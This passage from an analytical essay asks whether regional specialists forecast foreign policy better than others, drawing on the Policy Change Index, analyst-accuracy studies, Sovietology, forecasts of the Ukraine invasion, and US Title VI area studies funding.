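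Nearly all the hits also come from before 2018, when the researchers first published the index. They already knew which changes they hoped to find, although they took the list from other scholars' histories and got similar results with two-year and ten-year windows. They also admit that the model had some information from the future, because it learned the meanings of words from *People's Daily* articles covering the whole period from 1946 to 2017.

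Some of the warnings also came late. In early 1992, Deng Xiaoping toured southern China to promote reform, and that October the Party endorsed the slogan "Socialist Market Economy". The index didn't jump until a quarter or two later. A China specialist, or anyone who read about the tour in an English-language newspaper, could have forecast faster reform before the index jumped. Chan and Zhong didn't compare the index with forecasts by such readers.

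The Policy Change Index has had at least one real test. After it rose in early 2018 and early 2019, its developers predicted that China was unlikely to make a credible commitment to the large changes the United States wanted in trade talks, such as abandoning industrial policy. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (Zhong, 2024) reports that the talks broke down two weeks later. In January 2020, the two governments signed a partial agreement that included commitments on intellectual property, another of the American demands. The prediction was right about industrial policy but more doubtful on intellectual property.

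Chan and Zhong call the method "language-free" because a researcher can calculate the index without understanding Chinese. But the index gives only the timing of a change. To find out what was changing in 1993, they had to read samples of 75 articles and sort them by topic. They also needed regional expertise before building the index, to know which Chinese newspaper to use and how its editors worked.

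The index missed the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began as a covert operation against his opponents, and the 2008 stimulus, which was a response to a crisis that nobody in Beijing had planned for. Its successful warnings came before policies that leaders wanted the country to help carry out. If this holds for technology policy, reading official texts should help more with forecasting subsidies and industrial plans, which only work if companies know about them, than with forecasting a sudden export ban. The index is too coarse for most questions about technology policy, because something like a new rule on chatbots is unlikely to change the front page much.

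### Local and foreign stock analysts

Finance offers much larger samples, and the forecasters are predicting the same numbers. Stock analysts estimate how much a company will earn, and the company later reports its actual earnings. In *Do local analysts know more?*, Bae, Stulz and Tan (2008) compared analysts who lived in a company's country with analysts who lived elsewhere. Across 32 countries, the residents were more accurate, and the difference was statistically and economically significant even after the researchers allowed for differences between companies and between analysts.

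The residents' advantage was greater in countries where companies disclosed less information and did more to adjust their accounts to make profits look steadier. This is encouraging for regional expertise. Outsiders can read whatever a company or ministry publishes, so governments most want specialists on countries that disclose little.

However, a resident analyst may speak the language, know the managers or understand local accounting, and the comparison doesn't show which of these helps. *Local Analyst Earnings Forecast Advantages in Europe* raises another possibility, that managers adjust their reported earnings towards local analysts' forecasts. Those forecasts would then be more accurate partly because the companies were aiming at them. Governments rarely have a reason to make a foreign specialist's forecast come true.

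In that study, local analysts' forecasts were more accurate and more timely overall. The evidence was strongest in Germany and the Netherlands, but the results for Belgium and Switzerland were inconclusive. Foreign analysts had no advantage in any country, and those based in London were less accurate than their competitors, even though London is a major financial centre. *Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2022) describes the subject as still under considerable debate, though most studies have found that local analysts do better.

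Work on analysts of Chinese origin comes closer to separating the effects of background and residence. Du and colleagues found in 2017 that these analysts made more accurate forecasts about Chinese companies than other analysts did. Familiarity with the language and culture is the obvious explanation, but they may also have better contacts in the companies.

People may also trust forecasters who share their background for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding 'Home Bias' in the Global Stock Market* (2015) describes research in which local investors reacted more strongly to local analysts' forecasts, and foreign investors to foreign analysts'. Chinese investors reacted more to analysts educated in China than to analysts educated abroad, even when they were also Chinese. The researchers attributed these differences to social trust and rejected the explanation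 that local reports were more precise. A ministry could make the same mistake by trusting a specialist because of their years abroad, or by preferring a generalist who thinks like its own officials.

### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

Interest-rate decisions are closer to technology policy than company earnings are, because a committee of officials makes them. In *Geography or Skills*, Berger, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2008) studied forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's decisions from February 1999 to September 2005. The 268 professional forecasters worked in 98 cities in 15 countries.

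After allowing for differences in job, education and experience, the researchers found that forecasters in Washington had an average error about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower than others. The advantage was about 2 basis points for those in New York or another financial centre. Errors came in steps of 25 basis points, so the Washington advantage is equivalent to one fewer wrong forecast in about every six meetings. The best tenth of all forecasters beat the worst tenth by only 5 basis points, or by 10 at meetings where forecasters disagreed.

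Forecasters in American cities other than Washington and the financial centres did no better than foreign ones, so merely living in the United States didn't help. Distance from Washington made no significant difference. Working in a foreign country where English is the main language didn't help either, but this is a weak test of language skill because financial professionals everywhere use English. All the forecasters had access to the same newswires, so Berger and colleagues think the advantage came more from how people used information than from who received it first. Good forecasters may also move to New York or Washington, in which case their skill would be mistaken for an effect of location.

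Some local knowledge made forecasts worse. Forecasters made larger errors about national interest rates when inflation or job growth in their part of the United States was unusually far from its average, apparently because they gave too much weight to local conditions. A specialist who lives in Beijing or Brasília could make a similar mistake by assuming that people across the country share the mood in the capital.

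Experience inside the institution seemed more useful. Former employees of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors made smaller errors, although the evidence weakened when the researchers took location into account. General forecasting skill also mattered. People who were better than average at predicting inflation had errors about 1.7 basis points smaller, nearly as large an advantage as working in New York.

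### Why finance is easier than technology policy

Financial forecasters get much more practice than people who forecast technology policy. An analyst who predicts quarterly earnings for ten companies can check 40 forecasts a year against the results. The Federal Reserve's committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year, and it usually either leaves the rate alone or moves it by a quarter or half of a percentage point. Half of the forecasts in the study by Berger and colleagues came no more than five days before the decision, leaving little time for surprises. A forecast about a foreign AI law may take years to resolve.

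The financial results probably overstate how much residence would improve forecasts of technology policy, because resident financial analysts can learn from quick feedback which local signs to trust. The results could also understate the benefit, because foreign analysts can read a company's accounts in a standard format but have no equivalent for a ministry.

Even companies that disclose little eventually publish their earnings, but a secretive government may never reveal the plans it dropped. Local knowledge could be most valuable for such a country, yet specialists on it would have the fewest chances to find out whether their knowledge was useful.

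## What Soviet specialists predicted and missed

Hardly any Western specialists on the Soviet Union expected it to break up, as it did in December 1991. Their expertise should have been useful, because the Soviet government hid its plans and published misleading figures, and Western universities and intelligence agencies had spent more than forty years training people to see past them. The historian Richard Pipes, one of the best-known specialists, wrote in 1995 that no country had ever had so much money spent on studying it, and that the experts still "found themselves utterly unprepared". The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* quotes this charge and rejects it, at least for the intelligence agencies.

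The two sides often argue about different events. Specialists were much better at predicting slower growth and the change of leaders than Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, the loss of Eastern Europe or the break-up of the Soviet Union.

### From slower growth to the break-up

Specialists knew by 1964 that Soviet economic growth had slowed, as Trachtenberg (2018) shows in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*. In January of that year, the CIA reported that growth had fallen from between 6 and 10 per cent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. The *New York Times* ran several stories about the slowdown in 1964, and by 1966 the CIA's leading expert could call it "a well-known story". Critics still often deny that specialists understood even the economy. Igor Birman, an economist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, was wrong by nearly twenty years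 when he claimed that people started talking about Soviet economic problems only in 1981 or 1982.

However, recognising a slowdown is easier than predicting one. In 1959, the CIA's director cited a forecast that Soviet industry would grow by 8 or 9 per cent a year for another decade. Most analysts expected growth to slow at some point, but one of them admitted in 1966 that the sudden drop had come as a surprise, "like a horse going lame". Analysts did better in July 1977, when the CIA predicted that growth would slow over the next decade and force hard choices on the leadership. By the agencies' own figures, growth averaged 3.7 per cent a year in the early 1970s and only 1.6 per cent from 1979 to 1982.

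The size of the Soviet economy is more contentious. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the CIA, complained that economists had thought the economy was about three times as large as it was. In 1984, the CIA put Soviet output at 55 per cent of American output, so Moynihan's claim implies a true figure of about 18 per cent. Trachtenberg accepts that the CIA's estimates were probably too high, but finds little evidence that they were wrong by that much. He argues, in part, that a really poor country could not have built the Soviet armed forces.

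Some specialists also foresaw the change of leaders. In Abele (1990), *Looking Back at Sovietology*, the Stanford historian Alexander Dallin credits Jerry Hough and Seweryn Bialer, who both published books in 1980 about the younger generation that would soon take over. Hough was one of the few who expected both Gorbachev's rise and a strong turn towards reform. But in the late 1970s, he had written that any future change was highly likely to keep the framework of the existing system. This looks like what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, since Hough was good at judging who would rule but poor at judging whether the system would last.

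Almost nobody foresaw how far Gorbachev's reforms would go. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) compares what two specialists wrote in 1987. Archie Brown, a British scholar, was hopeful about reform, while William Odom, an American general, was sceptical, but neither thought that Gorbachev would abandon the system. Odom argued that the chances of controlling fundamental change would be "virtually nil", and inferred that Gorbachev must want something more limited. Fundamental change did happen, contrary to Odom's expectation, and it led to the loss of control he had predicted.

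The loss of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, and the political scientist Adam Przeworski called the failure to foresee it "a dismal failure of political science". *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (Berkowitz, 2008) is the best defence of the specialists' record on the break-up of the Soviet Union. Berkowitz, who began his career at the CIA, judges the intelligence agencies' record "generally good and sometimes outstanding" from documents they later declassified.

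| Date | What US intelligence told the government |
|---|---|
| Late 1985 | The country's troubles will not threaten Kremlin rule or cause economic collapse in the next five years |
| Spring 1989 | Gorbachev may fail, and a coup, a legal removal or an assassination is possible |
| April 1991 | The economy is in a "downward spiral", and hard-liners may attempt a coup |
| 17 August 1991 | There is a growing danger that hard-liners will cause large-scale violence |

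The 1985 estimate was wrong even within the five years that such estimates normally covered. By March 1990, Lithuania had declared independence and the Communist Party had given up its legal monopoly on power. Berkowitz excuses the estimate because the collapse came just after those five years, but the agencies had added "and for the foreseeable future" to their forecast.

The later warnings were better and grew stronger as the Soviet collapse approached, but they are impossible to score because the analysts wrote only that things "could" happen. The most encouraging detail for regional expertise comes from *The CIA Vindicated*, which reports that the CIA doubted Gorbachev's ability to keep control more than the other agencies did, and that within the CIA the office specialising in the Soviet Union doubted it most.

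In its last warning, the CIA told President George H. W. Bush that hard-liners might act before 20 August 1991, when several republics were due to sign a new treaty with Moscow. The plotters struck the day after the warning. Robert Gates, the adviser who handed Bush the report, remembered it as a warning of the coup, while Bush remembered having no specific information about what might happen or when. Even Gorbachev didn't know the date. A specialist could work out when a coup would make sense, but only someone close to the plotters could have known when it would happen.

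The sociologist Daniel Bell offered an explanation for this uneven record long before the collapse. Lipset and Bence quote his distinction between "crescive" changes, which build up gradually whatever anyone decides, and "enacted" changes, which leaders choose. Analysts can chart crescive changes but often fail to predict enacted ones. The slowdown and the ageing of the leadership were crescive, while Gorbachev's decisions were enacted. Most technology policy is also enacted, although a shortage of engineers or a growing dependence on foreign chips may build up for years beforehand.

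### Why specialists expected the system to last

Critics have proposed many explanations for the failure. One way to test them is to check whether people who lacked the supposed fault made better forecasts.

In *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, Cox (2009) puts much of the blame on theories of how the Soviet system worked, which led most writers to conclude that it would endure. Until the 1970s, most scholars used the totalitarian model, in which one party controlled society through ideology, surveillance and terror. Younger scholars replaced it with a pluralist model, in which ministries, regions and professions competed for influence and the government balanced their interests. The historian Martin Malia attacked the pluralists for treating the Soviet Union as "just another" modern society.

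Lipset and Bence argue that both models made a Soviet collapse hard to imagine, because the totalitarian model left little room for change from within and the pluralist model obscured the need for it. But each was also right about something important. Hough, a pluralist, expected serious reform, and Odom, who defended the totalitarian model, saw that serious reform would get out of control. Together, these two ideas would have given good reason to expect a collapse.

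Lipset and Bence also blame the specialists' mostly left-liberal politics, which they think made it hard to accept that a planned economy couldn't work. This explanation is less convincing, because they report that the political right was just as sure that nobody could overthrow the system from within.

The neglect of the non-Russian republics is a better explanation. Dallin complained that American scholars had studied the top of the Soviet hierarchy and knew "frightfully little" about how people thought and behaved elsewhere. Several of those who did predict a collapse treated nationalism as central, and the state did break up into its republics. Lipset and Bence point out that social scientists in general, not only Soviet specialists, had expected cities, schools and industry to weaken ethnic loyalties everywhere. Regional training may have made the neglect worse, since a scholar who learned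 Russian and lived in Moscow could count as an expert on the whole country without being able to read an Estonian or Ukrainian newspaper.

Reliance on official statistics explains less of what specialists missed than critics suppose, because some of those statistics showed serious problems. The demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, a pattern found in no industrial country outside the communist world. Better contacts in Moscow might not have helped much. The historian Walter Laqueur suspected that subordinates misled Soviet leaders, leaving them as ignorant of the economy as the Sovietologists were.

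Career incentives probably did some harm. *Getting it right, getting it wrong* (Kennedy-Pipe, 1999) reviews a book of essays in which Cox argues that universities trained people to study small subjects and look down on prediction. In 1980, for example, the American sociologist Randall Collins wrote an article predicting Soviet decline, but he had trouble getting journals to accept it. It finally appeared in 1986 in a book of his own essays. But intelligence analysts were employed to make predictions, and in 1985 they were no better than the professors at foreseeing a collapse, so university incentives can't have been the main cause of the failure. The field's funding, which came largely from government and foundations, may also have shaped what scholars studied.

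Malia also thought that Western economists had wrongly dismissed the gloomier estimates of Soviet émigrés. The émigrés may have been closer to the truth about the size of the economy, but Trachtenberg notes that their methods had critics too, and Birman was plainly wrong about when Western economists noticed the slowdown. The field had not always ignored émigrés, either. Researchers on Harvard's Refugee Interview Project questioned many of them in the early 1950s. And people who knew the system from the inside did not necessarily foresee its collapse. According to Lipset and Bence, even the most optimistic dissidents in Eastern Europe did not expect the regimes to fall soon.

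### People who predicted a collapse

A few people did predict that the Soviet Union would decline or collapse, and their reasons and dates varied a great deal.

| Forecaster | Background | Expected cause | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel Garder, 1965 | Russian-born French officer | The regime's "death struggle" | By 1970 |
| Andrei Amalrik, 1970 | Soviet dissident | A rigid regime, popular anger, nationalism and war with China | Early to mid-1980s |
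| Emmanuel Todd, 1976 | French historian and anthropologist | Social decay, visible in rising infant mortality | Within 10, 20 or 30 years |
| Bernard Levin, 1977 | British journalist | Secret reformers inside the Party | 14 July 1989 |
| Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, 1978 | French historian of Russia | Nationalism, above all in fast-growing Muslim republics | None |
| Randall Collins, 1980 | American sociologist | An empire too large for its resources | Probably before 2000 |

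Amalrik knew the country best and was right that the regime was rigid, that living standards would stop improving, and that nationalism would help destroy the state. But he expected the end to come through violent popular anger and a long war with China. There was no such war, and the break-up was fairly peaceful. He also expected the regime to grow steadily weaker and more self-destructive, whereas an energetic attempt at reform brought on the crisis.

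Carrère d'Encausse was the only academic specialist on Russia in the table, and she correctly saw the republics as a threat to the Soviet Union when most of her colleagues didn't. But the Baltic republics were the first to break away, and Russia and Ukraine then brought the union to an end. The Central Asian republics, whose growing populations she had stressed, were among the last to leave.

Todd was in his mid-twenties and had written a doctoral thesis on peasant communities in pre-industrial Europe. Infant mortality was a clever choice of evidence, because a government can hide a failing factory more easily than the effects of failing hospitals across a whole population. Infant mortality shows that something is badly wrong, but it doesn't explain why the leaders would loosen control rather than tighten it. Todd also gave a range of dates wide enough to cover most of the possibilities.

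Collins relied on a general theory of how empires rise and fall. He argued that the Soviet Union had taken on more than its resources could support, so the central government would eventually break down, and Moscow would then lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. This fits events after the failed coup of August 1991 quite well. *Macrohistory*, a critique of this kind of theory, objects that the Soviet economy, army and society were already decaying before the country's foreign policy visibly failed. The sociologist Sanderson (1995), in the mailing-list post *re: collapse*, accepted that Collins's prediction was correct but thought it might have been "a piece of luck".

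Lipset and Bence consider Levin's newspaper column perhaps the most accurate forecast of all. Levin expected new faces to appear in the Politburo and change to begin there, without gunfire in the streets. But Levin imagined officials who had secretly turned against the system, while Gorbachev set out to revive it. Levin chose the bicentenary of the French Revolution, in 1989, as the date "for neatness' sake", so its closeness to the fall of the Berlin Wall is not evidence of foresight.

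This list is also a poor test of any theory, because historians drew it up after 1991 by looking for people who had been right. Garder made the same sort of forecast as Amalrik, but few people remember it because the date he gave passed without incident. Nobody knows how many others did the same. Forecasters who were eventually right also look better when nobody counts the years in which they were wrong. The table below scores four imaginary forecasters who stated the chance of a Soviet collapse at the start of each five-year period from 1950 to 1994. The collapse happened in the last of the nine periods.

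| Stated probability of collapse | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent every time | 0.250 |
| 0 per cent every time | 0.111 |
| 5 per cent every time | 0.103 |
| 2 per cent until 1975, then 10, 15 and 50 per cent | 0.032 |

The permanent pessimist would be famous today but has by far the worst score. A constant forecast of 5 per cent scores respectably, even though it would have looked foolish in 1991. The best forecaster got the top score by raising the estimated chance of collapse as the evidence changed, and still put it at no more than 50 per cent in 1990. The intelligence agencies' warnings also grew stronger from 1985 to 1991, but they didn't include numbers to show by how much.

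A book that Brzezinski edited in 1969 gives a fairer sample, because he chose its 14 contributors before anyone knew the outcome. Six of them saw collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. Lipset and Bence report that these six included four of the book's six non-academics and two of its eight academics. This may mean that scholars were too attached to explaining how the system worked. But the difference is weak evidence, because six contributors picked at random would include at least four non-academics about 16 per cent of the time.

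Brzezinski was one of the six. In 1961, he had dismissed talk of a lasting Sino-Soviet split as naive, so a specialist who foresaw one surprise in the communist world could still miss another. In 1989, he listed the Soviet Union's break-up among five possible futures but thought "protracted but inconclusive turmoil" more likely for the next several years.

### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran offered specialists a better excuse than any of those above. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who hate their government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. Nobody can see how many others feel the same, so a small event can set off a revolution that surprises even its leaders. Kuran had presented the paper in March 1988, using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as examples, so he didn't make up the theory to fit the events of 1989.

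In Kuran's model, people choose between two public positions by comparing what each is worth to them:

Support the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Support the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here x is a person's private opinion, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and S is the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side with the opposition. The functions f and F are the rewards for joining each side, such as safety and company, which grow with that side's support. N is the value of being honest about one's opinion. One person has too little influence to affect the outcome, so the benefits of a revolution don't enter the calculation.

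In the simplest case, each side's reward equals its share of support and honesty counts equally, so people join the opposition once S, the share of society they expect to protest, is greater than 1 − x, where x is their private opposition to the government. Imagine two countries where 5 per cent of people always protest. In the first, everyone else has an x of 0.9. They detest the government but will protest only if they expect more than 10 per cent of society to do so. In the second, everyone else has an x of 0.1 and will wait for 90 per cent. The two countries look equally quiet to a visitor. If some accident brings another 6 per cent out to protest in each, the rest of the first country joins them and its government falls, while no one else joins in the second.

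Events in Czechoslovakia were similar. In November 1989, the activist Jan Urban proposed that the dissident group Charter 77 contest the elections due in June 1991, and friends laughed at the idea. A week later, mass demonstrations began that brought down the regime. It is hardly fair to blame foreign academics for missing the date when the opposition's own members were so wrong.

Kuran also explains why such revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once people stop hiding their opinions, historians find grievances everywhere and forget the signs of stability. In experiments, even people who had learned about this hindsight bias could reduce it but not eliminate it. Kuran argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) that revolutions would continue to come as surprises. Collins replied in the same symposium that good theory and accurate data make prediction possible.

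By Kuran's argument, specialists can be excused for missing the moment and the trigger of the collapse, but not for their confidence that the system would last. If people hide their opinions, the absence of protest is poor evidence of support, and a specialist who knows this should give both stability and collapse less extreme probabilities. Forecasters could also have allowed for the fact that, from 1987, Gorbachev was visibly making it safer to speak, which in Kuran's terms makes joining the opposition less risky.

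The theory also fits Eastern Europe better than Moscow. In the book that Kennedy-Pipe reviews, Stephen White points out that ordinary Russians played little part in the events of 1991. Politicians in the republics and a handful of plotters made many of the decisive choices. Most technology policy is closer to the Moscow case. A government can ban a foreign company's chips without public participation, so the opinions that matter are those of a few officials.

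### Forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine

Thirty years later, specialists on the same region had to forecast one such decision when Russia massed troops around Ukraine in late 2021. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveyed mostly English-language writing by experts from the months in between. Many of these experts, and probably most, had thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, as had Driedger and Polianskii.

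Experts who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine usually argued that an invasion would do Russia too much harm. The leading Russia scholars Samuel Greene and Graeme Robertson expected Vladimir Putin to avoid the risks. Victor Mironenko, who headed a centre for Ukrainian research at the Russian Academy of Sciences, warned that Ukraine would become "another Afghanistan". They were right that the war would be extremely damaging. Ivan Timofeev, who had also doubted there would be an invasion, explained in The Moscow Times' *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict With Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022) that the experts had understood the consequences but misjudged the decision. Odom had made the same mistake about Gorbachev in 1987.

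According to Driedger and Polianskii, the experts underestimated how much more military risk Russia's leaders had been accepting since the mid-2000s, and how badly informed those leaders were about Ukraine and the West, partly because officials told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Specialist knowledge may have made this harder to see. Experts had read solid research showing that Russia's rulers cared about money, survival and avoiding large wars, but nobody had yet measured how the rulers' attitude to risk was changing.

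The survey concludes that foxes outperformed hedgehogs again, because forecasts that considered several causes and admitted uncertainty did better. This may be true, but Driedger and Polianskii did not score the forecasts, and after an unexpected event, anyone who hedged will look wiser than those who didn't. They also didn't separate regional specialists from military analysts and theorists, so their survey can't show whether knowing Russia helped or hurt, a question they recommend studying.

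According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Ukraine's defence minister said three days before Russia's invasion that an attack wasn't imminent. Ukrainian officials knew the region very well, but they also had good reason to prevent panic, so their public statements may not have matched their private forecasts.

American and British intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would attempt a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They had secret information about the plan itself, which Bush lacked in August 1991. Their success is therefore better evidence for the value of good sources than of regional expertise. Knowing the plan was little help in predicting what would happen next, and the agencies were much less accurate about that. Some American officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

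Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which record a probability for each day, would make a useful third comparison. Driedger and Polianskii did not include them. A fair test would have to compare forecasts from the same dates, because forecasters had far less evidence in November 2021 than in the following February. It would also have to convert the specialists' words into numbers. On this question, "very unlikely" scores 0.81 if it means 10 per cent and 0.56 if it means 25 per cent. A platform forecast of 50 per cent on the same day would score 0.25. Even then, a single result would prove little, as with RAND's question on lithography machines.

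The experience doesn't seem to have made specialists more cautious. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* criticizes most analysts for then predicting the course of the war with the same assurance as before.

Forecasts of technology policy are open to the same error. Suppose a specialist calculates that a ban on exporting some mineral would badly hurt the country considering it, and is 80 per cent sure that the leaders see this too. If they do, the chance of a ban is perhaps 5 per cent. If they don't, it might be 60 per cent. The overall probability is:

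0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16

A specialist who assumes that the leaders make the same calculation will estimate the risk at 5 per cent, less than a third of the right figure. Three-quarters of the risk comes from the possibility that the leaders see the costs differently, and more research into the costs won't reduce that possibility.

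## What Cold War area studies funding produced

American foundations and the federal government paid to train many of the specialists who failed to foresee the Soviet collapse. That failure is a poor measure of whether the funding worked, because the funders mainly wanted more people who knew foreign languages and regions. Federal evaluators counted those people without checking their forecasts.

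### The money and its purpose

Area studies is university teaching and research organised by world region, with language training at its core. Its first funding came from private foundations. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, financed Harvard's Russian Research Center, which opened in 1948, and the Ford Foundation later supported area studies at many universities.

The federal government also began funding area studies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Title VI of the 1958 National Defense Education Act funded university language and area studies centres. The National Research Council's *International Education and Foreign Languages* (2007), a review that Congress ordered, quotes the Education Department as saying the act was meant to supply enough "trained expertise" for national security. The early programme favoured strategically important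 languages that few American universities taught, including Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Hindi/Urdu.

Congress widened the purpose of area studies funding over time. In 1980, it moved Title VI into the Higher Education Act and put more weight on general education. A separate act in 1983 supported research and training on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. In response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress raised funding for Title VI and a related overseas programme by 10 per cent.

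Congress gave Title VI a modest $93.1 million for 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Language and International Studies*. Language and area centres received $28.9 million, an average of $231,000 each, which implies about 125 centres. Another $29.1 million paid for fellowships that averaged $27,000, enough for about 1,080 students. Most of the rest went to business education, undergraduate teaching, research and specialised language centres.

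Title VI covers only a small part of a centre's costs, and the university pays the rest. Supporters see this as a strength, since a small grant leads a university to spend much more of its own money. Sharing the costs also makes it hard to attribute results to the grant, because the university might have hired the same teacher of Turkish without it.

### What evaluators counted

Between 2001 and 2003, Title VI centres offered 276 "less commonly taught" languages, a group that includes Arabic and Chinese as well as much rarer ones. The government's two main language schools, which train soldiers and diplomats, offered only 74 of them.

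In 2000, the National Foreign Language Center, a research group that the Education Department paid to evaluate the programme, reported that universities with Title VI centres taught 59 per cent of graduate students in the less commonly taught languages. For the least commonly taught, the share was 81 per cent. Title VI had also supported more than half of the textbooks that universities used for the less commonly taught languages. These figures don't show how many people would have studied a language such as Uzbek without the grants, because the law told the department to pick centres for their "excellence", so the money tended to go where the teaching was already strong.

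The National Foreign Language Center evaluated the language teaching but not area studies, although a forecaster predicting whether a ministry will drop a bill needs to understand the ministry as well as read its announcements.

The National Research Council's review was broader. Congress set aside $1.5 million for it, and it was the first since the early 1980s. The table compares its scope with that of the earlier evaluation and with the measures that the U.S. Department of Education set for a new Title VI programme in 2026.

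| Evaluation | What it covered |
|---|---|
| National Foreign Language Center, 2000 | Shares of language students, and textbooks |
| National Research Council, 2007 | Language and area teaching across the education system, public outreach, shortages of experts, research and training, teaching materials, new technology, business needs, and minority recruitment to international careers |
| Education Department, 2026 | Students who take and complete intermediate or advanced language courses, new degree programmes, participants active in research and training, and participants in relevant jobs or further study |

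Congress chose the eight subjects of the 2007 review, and none was the accuracy of forecasts or the quality of advice to government. The closest was the shortage of experts, which concerns how many there are. Even on these subjects, the Council sometimes had too little evidence to judge individual programmes or compare their contributions.

The department's last measure for 2026 tracks people's later employment, which is better than counting textbooks. But it doesn't measure whether their judgments are accurate, so an analyst who misjudges China for twenty years would count the same as one who is nearly always right.

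Evaluators could have done more. The law allowed the department to fund research into how employers used the programme's graduates. Scoring forecasts is also practical, at least inside government, since Mandel and Barnes scored more than 2,000 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. University scholars would be harder to score because few write down probabilities, but an evaluator could have asked them to.

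### Poor service or a useful reserve?

The programme's critics had their best chance to change it in 2003, when Congress was preparing to renew it. They included Martin Kramer of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, Stanley Kurtz of the Hudson Institute, and a former diplomat who had helped run the programme. They complained that the centres had drifted from language training towards area studies and neglected what the State and Defense Departments needed. They also complained that scholars in some fields, above all Middle East studies, were hostile to American foreign policy and tolerated little disagreement. The critics wanted a board to oversee the programme, and a House bill would have created one, but the board's proposed powers caused another dispute.

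The complaint about uniform opinions matters most for forecasting. If specialists on a region share the same politics, they may make the same mistakes, and averaging their forecasts won't remove those mistakes. But people who agree can also be right, so the critics needed to show that more uniform fields forecast worse, and nobody had the forecasting scores to do so. Kramer has also faulted Middle East specialists for failing to anticipate major events, but a list of famous misses is as weak as evidence as a list of people who foresaw the Soviet collapse.

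The National Research Council took no position on political bias, which was outside its remit, though some members remarked that the left had alleged it as vigorously as the right. The Council partly accepted the complaint about service to government, concluding that Title VI was not designed to meet agencies' immediate language needs and that the government's own schools were better suited to that.

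Defenders of Title VI say its purpose is to maintain a reserve of knowledge. They argue that the United States should keep some experts on every country because no one can tell which will matter next. After September 2001, for example, federal agencies used teaching materials for Central Asian languages that Title VI had begun funding in the 1960s. The Council took this example from David Wiley of Michigan State University's African Studies Center. Wiley worked in the field that Title VI funds, but his claim is specific enough to check.

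A rough calculation shows why a reserve can be worthwhile even if each part of it will probably go unused. Suppose that each of 100 rarely taught languages has a 1 per cent chance of becoming urgently important in the next ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them will is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A forecaster who predicts for every language that the government will not need it will be right about 99 times in 100, but the government will still probably need one of those languages. This defence of the funding therefore assumes that forecasts of where trouble will come are poor, and it does not require the specialists to be good forecasters.

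The defenders' argument is a sound answer to people who would close the centres because Sovietologists failed to predict the Soviet collapse in 1991. It is much less useful to a ministry deciding whether to hire the centres' graduates as forecasters. Pashto speakers are plainly valuable in a crisis in Afghanistan because they can read documents and question witnesses, but the defenders don't address whether such speakers can also predict what the Afghan government will do.

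### Why the record can't show an effect on forecasts

Suppose that someone had scored the forecasts of Title VI graduates and found them better than other analysts' forecasts. The training would not necessarily deserve the credit. Students choose to spend years on a difficult language, and universities pick the most promising applicants for fellowships, so the graduates would probably have differed from other analysts anyway:

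Observed gap = effect of the training + gap that would have existed without it

For example, if former fellows had an average Brier score of 0.17 and other analysts 0.20, the training would seem to have lowered the fellows' score by 0.03. But if the fellows would have scored 0.18 without it, because they were already more curious and more careful readers, the training lowered their score by only 0.01. The comparison could also understate the effect of training if banks hired the best forecasters among the graduates and left the others to the government.

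Comparing regions would not show whether funding improved forecasts, because the regions that attract funding are often hard to forecast. Governments pay for expertise on places that worry or surprise them, and the National Research Council describes how attention moved from Europe and the Soviet Union to the developing world, then to Japan, and later to the Middle East and Central Asia. The best-funded regions could therefore have the worst forecasting records even if the funding improved every forecast.

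A comparison over time has similar problems. The world changed in many ways besides Title VI between 1950 and 1970, and we can't observe what would have happened in the United States without the programme. The best evidence would come from people or universities that lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their ability. In 2025, the government withdrew the money from all of them at once, which left no funded group for comparison.

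### Cancelled, restored and withdrawn again

In September 2025, the Education Department cancelled all 228 Title VI grants. The fullest account is *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* (Magdó 2026), whose author helps run one of the centres, at the University of Pittsburgh. The department sent every centre the same notice and gave no evidence that any had performed badly. *Funding for International Education Terminated*, from NAICU, an association of private universities, reports that the department called the grants inconsistent with the administration's priorities and moved the $86 million to historically Black colleges and universities.

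About 1,900 students lost fellowships worth more than $30 million, which would have supported the study of over 100 languages. Many centres used leftover grants and university money to help students who had expected support for the academic year, but some universities could afford much more than others. Some universities also froze or ended language teaching jobs. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill announced it would close its six area studies centres but, after receiving hundreds of pages of protest letters, said it was revising the decision.

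Around the end of January 2026, Congress voted with bipartisan support to fund Title VI again. In June, the U.S. Department of Education invited applications for a single new programme to replace the earlier domestic ones and expected to make about 50 awards (Blake 2026, *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed*). In its *Notice Announcing Centers Aligned With Areas of National Need Program Competition*, the department offered each centre up to $1.4 million over four years and gave preference to proposals involving artificial intelligence. Fifty grants of that size would cost $70 million, almost exactly what Congress had provided for the year, so the department may have planned to pay for all four years at once.

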